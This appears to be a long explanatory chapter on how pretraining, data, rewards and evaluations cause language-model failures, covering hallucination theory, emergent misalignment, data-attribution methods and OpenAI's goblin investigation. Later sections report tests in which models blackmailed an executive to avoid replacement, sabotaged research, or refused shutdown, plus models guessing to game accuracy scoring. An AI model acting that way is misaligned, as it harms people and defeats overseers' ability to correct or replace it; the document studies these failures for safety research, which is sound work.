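We should expect a good predictor of text to make some errors, such as repeating the myth that we use 10% of our brains. A developer could blame that error on the training text, which contains the myth. A stronger claim is that pretraining would lead a model to write falsehoods even if everything it had read were true. If that is right, removing falsehoods from the training data won't be enough to stop the model from writing them.

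Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for the stronger claim in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, and the model's training data is unlikely to have contained all three wrong dates.

### From writing to judging

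Kalai and colleagues show that a model which predicts text well will make errors, even when its training text is true. They do this by relating text generation to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents word for word, but it would then predict new text poorly.

The analysis divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. It assumes that the training text comes from a source that produces only valid texts. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it writes belongs to E.

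They then use the model to take a quiz. Half the items are texts from the source, and half are errors picked evenly from E. The model accepts an item if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The share of the quiz it gets wrong is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". The result is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, concerns the texts that the model accepts. It is the difference between how often the model writes one of them and how often the source does. A small δ means that the model is calibrated, at least in this limited sense.

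Suppose every text has the form "X was born on" followed by a date, and 1,000 people appear equally often in the source. The model has learned 800 of their birthdays. It has no information about the other 200, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of them.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| \|V\|/\|E\| | 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones | 0.003 |
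| Threshold for accepting a text | 1/\|E\| | 1 in 364,000 |
| Probability of each date for an unknown person | 1/1,000 × 1/365 | 1 in 365,000, so the model rejects it |
| err_iiv | The model rejects 200 of the 1,000 true statements, and these fill half the quiz | 0.10 |
| δ | The model and the source both produce accepted texts 80% of the time | 0 |
| Lower bound on err | 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0 | 0.197 |

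The true error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because the model writes about an unknown person 20% of the time and picks a wrong date in 364 out of 365 of those cases.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. The model writes each error it accepts with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that error appears in the quiz with probability only 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. A calibrated model writes the rejected texts, taken together, as often as the source does. It writes each one with probability at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and errors make up the rest of the probability of writing a rejected text.

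A model can escape the bound by having a large δ. If it wrote "I don't know" about the 200 unknown people, it would make no errors, but it would write that phrase far more often than the source does. The pretraining objective penalises this, so training pushes the model back towards guessing. When the text gives an unknown person's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has a loss of about 5.9 on the date. A model that puts 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of about 8.2.

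The same pressure keeps δ small in general. If a model gave its accepted texts 90% of its probability when they make up only 80% of the source, scaling their probabilities down would lower the loss. Some evidence that this happens in practice comes from OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough either, since a calibrated model would learn to write the phrase about as often as it appears in the text and would guess the rest of the time.

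### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the birthdays missing from a training set, which can't be counted directly. If you read mentions of people's birthdays in random order, the chance that the next mention is of somebody new is roughly the share of mentions so far that are of people mentioned exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. Their rough rule is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

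The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose the training data contain a million birthday mentions. Of these, 200,000 are the only mention of somebody, and the other 800,000 cover 40,000 people mentioned 20 times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 83% of the people are singletons. The model might still get all of the singletons' birthdays right, because the rate only indicates how many other people are missing from the training data.

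The exact version for arbitrary facts, those with no pattern that would let anyone work them out, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The formula holds with a probability of at least 99%. Its third term makes a large difference when N is small. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 7.7% for a million mentions and 18% for 100 million, so the rough rule is a good summary only for very large training sets. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above sr, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general.

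*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. This relationship is also consistent with the fact that models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, since capitals appear often in training text.

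The theory fits invented references less well. Researchers mention their publications on personal web pages, CVs and lists of references, so few publications should be singletons, yet language models have been notorious for making them up. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but it means that invented references need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse store of titles than a database.

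*Innovation*, a May 2026 extension of the theory, identifies a different limit. It finds that the original version, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, has no notion of truth apart from the source of the training text. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it's true. The 2025 version lets the investigator choose which texts are errors, so E can be limited to falsehoods, but it then has to assume that the source never produces any text in E.

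Even under the theory's assumptions, the objective and the training data are both causes by the but-for test, and the error comes from their interaction. The same objective would have produced few wrong dates if the training data had mentioned everyone's birthday many times. The incomplete data would also have done little harm if the objective had rewarded "I don't know" about strangers. The objective is the more natural one to blame only because no developer could collect every fact.

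### Ciphers and letter counts

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues tried to predict errors from the pretraining objective. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to make no difference. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was right 51% of the time when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable.

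The cipher experiment was a real test, because the prediction could have failed. But it varied the probability of the answer, not the objective, and a sentence's probability also depends on the training text. *Embers of Autoregression* lists the training task, the distribution of training text and the model's architecture as three separate influences. The cipher results are good evidence that pretraining affected GPT-4's behavior, but they don't show which part of pretraining was responsible.

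Later training can reduce such errors a good deal, as it has in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When McCoy's group repeated its tests in 2024 on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, o1 did much better than its predecessors. But it was still more accurate, and needed fewer steps, when the answer was probable.

A simpler case is counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it replied 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Both models learned to predict text, so the objective didn't make the error unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to a poor model. A language model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it can't read the letters directly, but it can count them if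 it spells the word out first.

The fault in the architecture is easier to see in trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model should continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same words starting with "He" with "his mind". The model receives only "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time, no matter what text it trains on or for how long.

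### Why guessing survives later training

A model doesn't have to keep the habits it learned from predicting text. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Fine-tuning has reduced hallucination and could teach a model to abstain, but finished assistants still guess.

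Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how people test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore can't lower the score, and a student who understands this answers every question. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

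Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores nothing. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. In other words, a guess pays only if the model is more confident than the threshold.

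| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 80% sure | Expected score if 40% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −5.0 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which the *Nature* version corrects to 3. A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random is right once in 365 times, so guessing raises its expected score only if the threshold is below about 0.3%, as it is on ordinary tests, where the threshold is zero.

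The objective and gaps in the data together explain why a pretrained model invents birthdays, while the tests are meant to explain why developers haven't trained the habit away. Changing every leaderboard would not affect a model that has only been pretrained, and changing the objective might not help for long if developers kept choosing whichever finished model guessed best.

The *Nature* version adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues first asked the questions unchanged, then asked them with a note telling the model to make its best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

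| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that counted right answers on the plain questions would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. Adding the note reverses that order. The note also raised GPT-5-mini's errors by 56 points without any change to the model, so the note triggered those errors. GPT-5-mini gained only about 6 points of right answers from the 62 points of questions it newly attempted, so abstaining on the plain questions had mostly prevented errors.

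In a second experiment, a model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With plain questions and a penalty of 1 for errors, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. But it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, and the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also fell. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have had a reason to reject the method despite the higher score. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

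This is convincing about incentives, but it isn't direct evidence of how any model came to guess. Getting that evidence would require training two copies of a model identically except for the grading, then comparing how often each one guesses. Stating the rule also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With penalties of 3 and 9, and without the second answer as a check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

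Users also rarely name a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They note that OpenAI's written specification ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. The right numbers depend on the use, because an invented weight limit for a lift could kill somebody, while an invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm.

### Same objective, different guessing rates

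If the objective explained how much a finished model guesses, models that share the objective should guess about equally often. They don't. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, it argued much as Kalai and colleagues do that scoring without a penalty gives both models and laboratories a reason to attempt every question. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a hallucination rate:

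hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out the questions a model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate at 59% in November, at its highest effort setting. The company's October results had Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, also at its highest setting, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. All three models start from next-token prediction, so that shared objective can't explain why one guesses about fifteen times as often as another.

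Differences in size don't explain it either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Rates can also change without a new objective. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate for OpenAI's top model had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Effort settings may matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort in October and is now 4% at medium effort.

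The objective may still be to blame for guessing in general. As with the lamp shop's prompts and models, the answer depends on what is being compared. Someone who asks why GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than Gemini 4 Argon should look at what the two companies did differently, including their data, fine-tuning and settings. But learning to predict text is still a reasonable explanation for why language models have a tendency to guess that developers must train away.

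A low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is good, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the list at 79%, and it also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it didn't get right. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, which is among the worse rates on the list.

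The prompt can also hide a model's ability to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, written by another model. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. Someone who tried only the original prompt might have concluded that pretraining had left Gemma unable to abstain.

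## When is the training data or the fine-tuning at fault?

A training example is easy to identify as the cause of a failure when the model repeats it. If the lamp shop's chatbot promises refunds in the exact words of an old returns page, the developer can search the training data for those words and delete the page. But training can also produce behaviour that looks nothing like the examples, and then searching for similar text won't find the cause.

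The best-known case is an experiment published in 2025 by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had security holes, without warning the user. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful or hostile to people. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues revisit the experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

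Two control experiments narrowed down the cause:

| Requests in training | Answers in training | Later behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming tasks | Secure code | Normal |
| Ordinary programming tasks | Insecure code | Broadly misaligned |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | Normal |

The insecure answers and the ordinary requests were both causes by the but-for test, because changing either one prevented the misalignment. They interacted, like the lamp shop's vague prompt and model A, except that both were in the training data. Betley's group suggested that only a malicious person would write code with hidden security flaws in response to an ordinary request, so the model learned to behave like one. A helpful assistant would write the same code for a teacher who asked for it.

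### Removing data and training again

The most direct way to find out whether some data caused a behaviour is to remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They suspected that a model trained on many descriptions of AIs misbehaving learns to predict that an AI will misbehave, and then misbehaves itself when a prompt identifies it as an AI.

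The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it by repeating other text. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. Each test question described a dilemma and offered one good and one bad action.

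| Pretraining text | Bad choices on questions the invented documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points, so that text contributed to the bad choices. It is less clear which parts of the text mattered, because the filter removed favourable discussion as well as stories about evil robots. Adding more bad examples had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. A model that chose at random between two actions would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is hardly evidence that it leaned towards bad behaviour. The 9% is much better evidence that the documents about good AIs taught the model something.

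Later training can change such a result. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a bad habit may be easier to target with fine-tuning if the model learned it clearly early on. A developer who measured the effect of the documents about badly behaved AIs only at the end of pretraining would have been wrong about whether they made the final product better or worse.

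Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100 AI chips, or more than two years on a single chip, so repeating one for every suspicious document is impractical.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what adding or removing one training example would do, without training the model again. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

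I_f(z) = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ\*)

where z is the training example, θ\* stands for the trained model's parameters, and f is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a refund promise.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∇L(z, θ\*) | The gradient of the loss on z, which gives, for each parameter, how fast that loss would rise if the parameter increased |
| −H⁻¹ | The inverse of the Hessian, H, with a minus sign. H describes how the average loss over all the training data curves around θ\*. Its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is large where moving them would barely hurt performance on the other data |
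| ∇f(θ\*)ᵀ | How fast f would change as each parameter changed, which converts the change in parameters into a change in f |

Dividing the result by the number of training examples estimates the effect of adding one copy of z. Reversing the sign gives the effect of removing one.

The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Suppose the lamp shop uses a single number to predict how many days after purchase a faulty lamp will come back, and the loss is half the squared error. Ten lamps came back after 20 days on average, so θ\* is 20. An eleventh lamp comes back after 42 days, so the gradient of its loss is 20 − 42 = −22. H is 1, and the gradient of f is also 1 because f is the prediction itself. The influence is therefore 22, and dividing by ten gives an estimated rise of 2.2 days in the prediction. Retraining on all eleven lamps gives a prediction of 242/11 = 22 days, a rise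 of 2 days. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula is a linear approximation.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and breaks each layer's part of H into much smaller tables.

One of the outputs Grosse and colleagues studied was an assistant's refusal to be shut down, in which it wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply but were about other things, including Anglican bishops in America. In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers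 concluded that such replies come from imitating similar behaviour in the training text, not from sophisticated planning. Their evidence is indirect, because the assistant had been fine-tuned but they calculated the influences for pretrained models. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

A deeper problem is that the formula assumes training ended at a single lowest point of the loss, which isn't true of large neural networks. The version that Grosse and colleagues used estimates only how the finished model would change if someone trained it a little on z while keeping its parameters and outputs close to their present values. It can miss an example that changed the course of training early on. Their estimates also fell almost to zero when a training passage had its key phrases in the reverse order. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025)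 tested EK-FAC on a model with 2.8 billion parameters and found that it performed poorly and sometimes gave different results when the calculation was repeated with the same settings. That test ranked only 400 passages, though, so there may have been few relevant ones to find.

A better test is to remove examples based on their scores and train the model again. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which produced emergent misalignment. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, with 12 runs for each comparison.

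| Examples removed | Misaligned answers to test questions |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

So the scores do contain information about causes. But removing the worst examples left most of the misalignment in place, and training on a random 5% of the advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. The misalignment is overdetermined on a large scale, so no single piece of advice passes the but-for test, and Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each piece a degree of responsibility of one in several thousand.

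Influence also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between the rankings from different runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were usually 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. Developers therefore can't rely on a list of harmful examples made for a different model. The scores also don't explain why an example matters. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to be more influential, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the model less than choosing them by score. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also checked their rankings by retraining and likewise found that examples of the same harmful type differ in their effects.

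### Tracing through internal representations

Another method compares what happens inside the model when it reads a training example with what happens when it produces the bad output. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe it in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026). At one layer of the network, they record the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and a gradient, which gives the direction to change the state at the start of the answer to make that answer more likely. They join the two into one list of numbers and rank the training examples by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the list for the bad output.

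To test the method, Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones, fine-tuned models on the mixture and tried to find the harmful examples again. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the search took about 22 minutes, and 99.9% of the method's top 100 results were harmful examples. A standard influence function took 20 hours, and only 10.8% of its top results were harmful examples. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the standard function ran out of memory, while the new method took five hours and was right 98.5% of the time. In another test, the researchers planted examples that gave the chemical symbol for silver as Na, the symbol for sodium. The method found these examples and picked out the token "Na" within them.

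These are impressive results on an easy kind of problem. Li and colleagues planted the cause themselves, because real training data have no labels showing which examples caused an output. The planted examples also closely resembled the bad outputs. Emergent misalignment would be harder to trace, since the outputs are about Nazis or medicine and the training examples are computer code. Li and colleagues also measured success by how many planted examples the method found, which doesn't show whether it found the examples that matter most. In one experiment, Paulo and colleagues used an equal mixture of good and bad advice. An ordinary safety classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and better than influence scores did, yet filtering by influence score changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

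Sometimes the cause is a pattern across many harmless examples. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that models also learn the accidental features of a collection. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then gave 5+8=13 as the correction. It could add the numbers, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting people. Outsiders can't search Claude's training data for the source, so Murray and colleagues traced similar failures in Tülu 3, whose developers have published all its data. They tested their explanations by changing the data and training again. Many of the causes were simple, such as using a narrow set of examples to represent a broad idea.

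### Where the goblins came from

A reward can also teach a model an accidental feature. CSET's account of the goblins in OpenAI's models mentions two fine-tuning processes that reinforced each other. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation step by step.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Its use grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. If the cause had been a general fashion for goblins on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

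The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which didn't explain why the models mentioned goblins in particular or why mentions increased from one model to the next. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words.

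That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it couldn't directly explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from conversations with the prompt to those without it. This is plausible, though another change affecting both would have produced the same pattern.

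OpenAI also found that the habit could outlast the reward, because developers sometimes reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. The Nerdy prompt therefore can't have triggered GPT-5.5's goblins, though the reward that went with it may have helped create the habit.

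| Link in the chain | OpenAI's fix |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy prompt triggers talk of creatures | Withdraw the personality |
| The reward favours creature words | Remove that reward from training |
| Model outputs carry the words into new training data | Filter out examples that contain them |
| GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause | Add an instruction to the prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding product |

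The Codex instruction was only a stopgap, and OpenAI even published a command that removes it, for users who want the goblins back.

Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, which is good evidence that the personality was the trigger. The evidence about the reward is less direct, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without it. Still, each step of the investigation explained something the previous step had left open, and it is hard to think of another single cause that would fit all the figures.

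### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as an email agent at a fictional firm. In the main blackmail test, the model's instructions were to serve American interests. It then read emails revealing that the firm was abandoning this goal, that a new system would soon replace the model, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%.

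Anthropic had written the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to succeed, and it knew of no such case in real use. It also tested the two triggers, the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, separately. Models misbehaved at least sometimes with either trigger alone and behaved well with neither, so removing only one would not have reliably fixed the problem.

The disposition was a separate problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for its source. They considered three explanations:

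- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Claude had drawn a bad lesson from other training, such as training on capabilities.
- The safety training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

Anthropic's researchers now think the failure came largely from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without the software tools an agent uses. On this account, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

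Several experiments support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had become attached to that name. Misbehaviour was still fairly common with the name Claude, so this can't be the whole explanation. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail. After the usual fine-tuning, it misbehaved less than a model that hadn't been trained on the stories. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the safety training, behaviour in the tests improved faster, although the tools were of no use for the tasks.

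The evidence against the other two explanations is more uneven. Kutasov and colleagues ran further reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model and found that alignment kept improving, which they took as evidence against both. However, they chose training tasks that target harmlessness. The result suggests that such tasks weren't encouraging blackmail, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training on capabilities was, because the run didn't include capabilities tasks.

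Kutasov and colleagues also compared several repairs. The figures in the first three rows of the table are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. The last row comes from a separate experiment on blackmail alone.

| Added training | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
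| Similar transcripts in which the assistant also gives ethical reasons | 22% | About 3% |
| Conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, which is its written specification, and stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

The researchers produced the transcripts with reasons by giving the model an extra instruction about ethics when it wrote its replies. They deleted the instruction before training on the transcripts.

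The small improvement in the first row counts against the simplest version of the gap explanation. If Claude had only lacked examples of how to behave in such situations, 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar ones should have helped a lot. The advice conversations were much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the assistant took no action, yet they worked better with far less text. The gap in the safety training seems to have had more to do with reasons than with situations. Kutasov and colleagues draw a similar lesson for training but acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

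### Does a working fix prove a cause?

Suppose the lamp shop's chatbot promises refunds because raters rewarded pleasing replies. The developer wrongly suspects an old returns page and fine-tunes the model on a thousand conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a refund. The promises stop, but the fine-tuning would have stopped them whether the raters or the page had caused them, so its success isn't evidence for either cause.

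The repairs to Claude have the same weakness. Stories about kind AIs might reduce blackmail even if a badly designed reward had taught it. Every successful repair identifies a cause only in the thin sense that the model lacked the repair before. The but-for test again counts too many things as causes, as it did with the lamp shop's electricity supply. Calling a missing ingredient a gap requires an argument that the training should have contained it. One can reasonably argue this about tool use in a model that was going to work as an agent, but it is harder to argue about fictional AIs who set healthy boundaries and manage self-criticism, which Anthropic's later stories included.

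Removing the suspected cause of a failure gives better evidence about what caused it than adding something good does, because a general improvement is less likely to explain the result. But removal may be a less effective fix. Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced bad choices much less than leaving it in and adding documents about good AIs. A developer who only wants a better model should therefore add the documents.

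An investigator can also run the test in reverse, by training an unaffected model on the suspected data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified patterns of internal activity that controlled emergent misalignment in four open models, and traced those patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those pages didn't make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model wrote using the same material did. The pages may still have mattered during pretraining, where the training setting is different, but the tracing alone doesn't establish this.

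A repair can also appear to work because the test is too narrow. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string, 25% were misaligned. They call this conditional misalignment. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

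Anthropic similarly found that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Developers should therefore test a repair both on situations unlike those used in the repair and on situations that resemble the original bad data.

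### The same data with a different instruction

Betley's group found that fine-tuning on insecure code had a different effect when the users in the training examples had asked for it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this finding into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. Before fine-tuning, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. The instruction is absent when people use the finished model.

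In a simple demonstration, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the finished model answered in English, often in capitals. When they used an instruction to write in capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals. The training answers were the same each time.

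Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the loss on that word is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. Because the loss is already so low with the instruction, training hardly changes how much Spanish the model uses in general.

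The method also reduced emergent misalignment. After training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still wrote insecure code but rarely misbehaved in other conversations. Telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a very similar instruction that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not, so the instruction's meaning matters, not just its presence.

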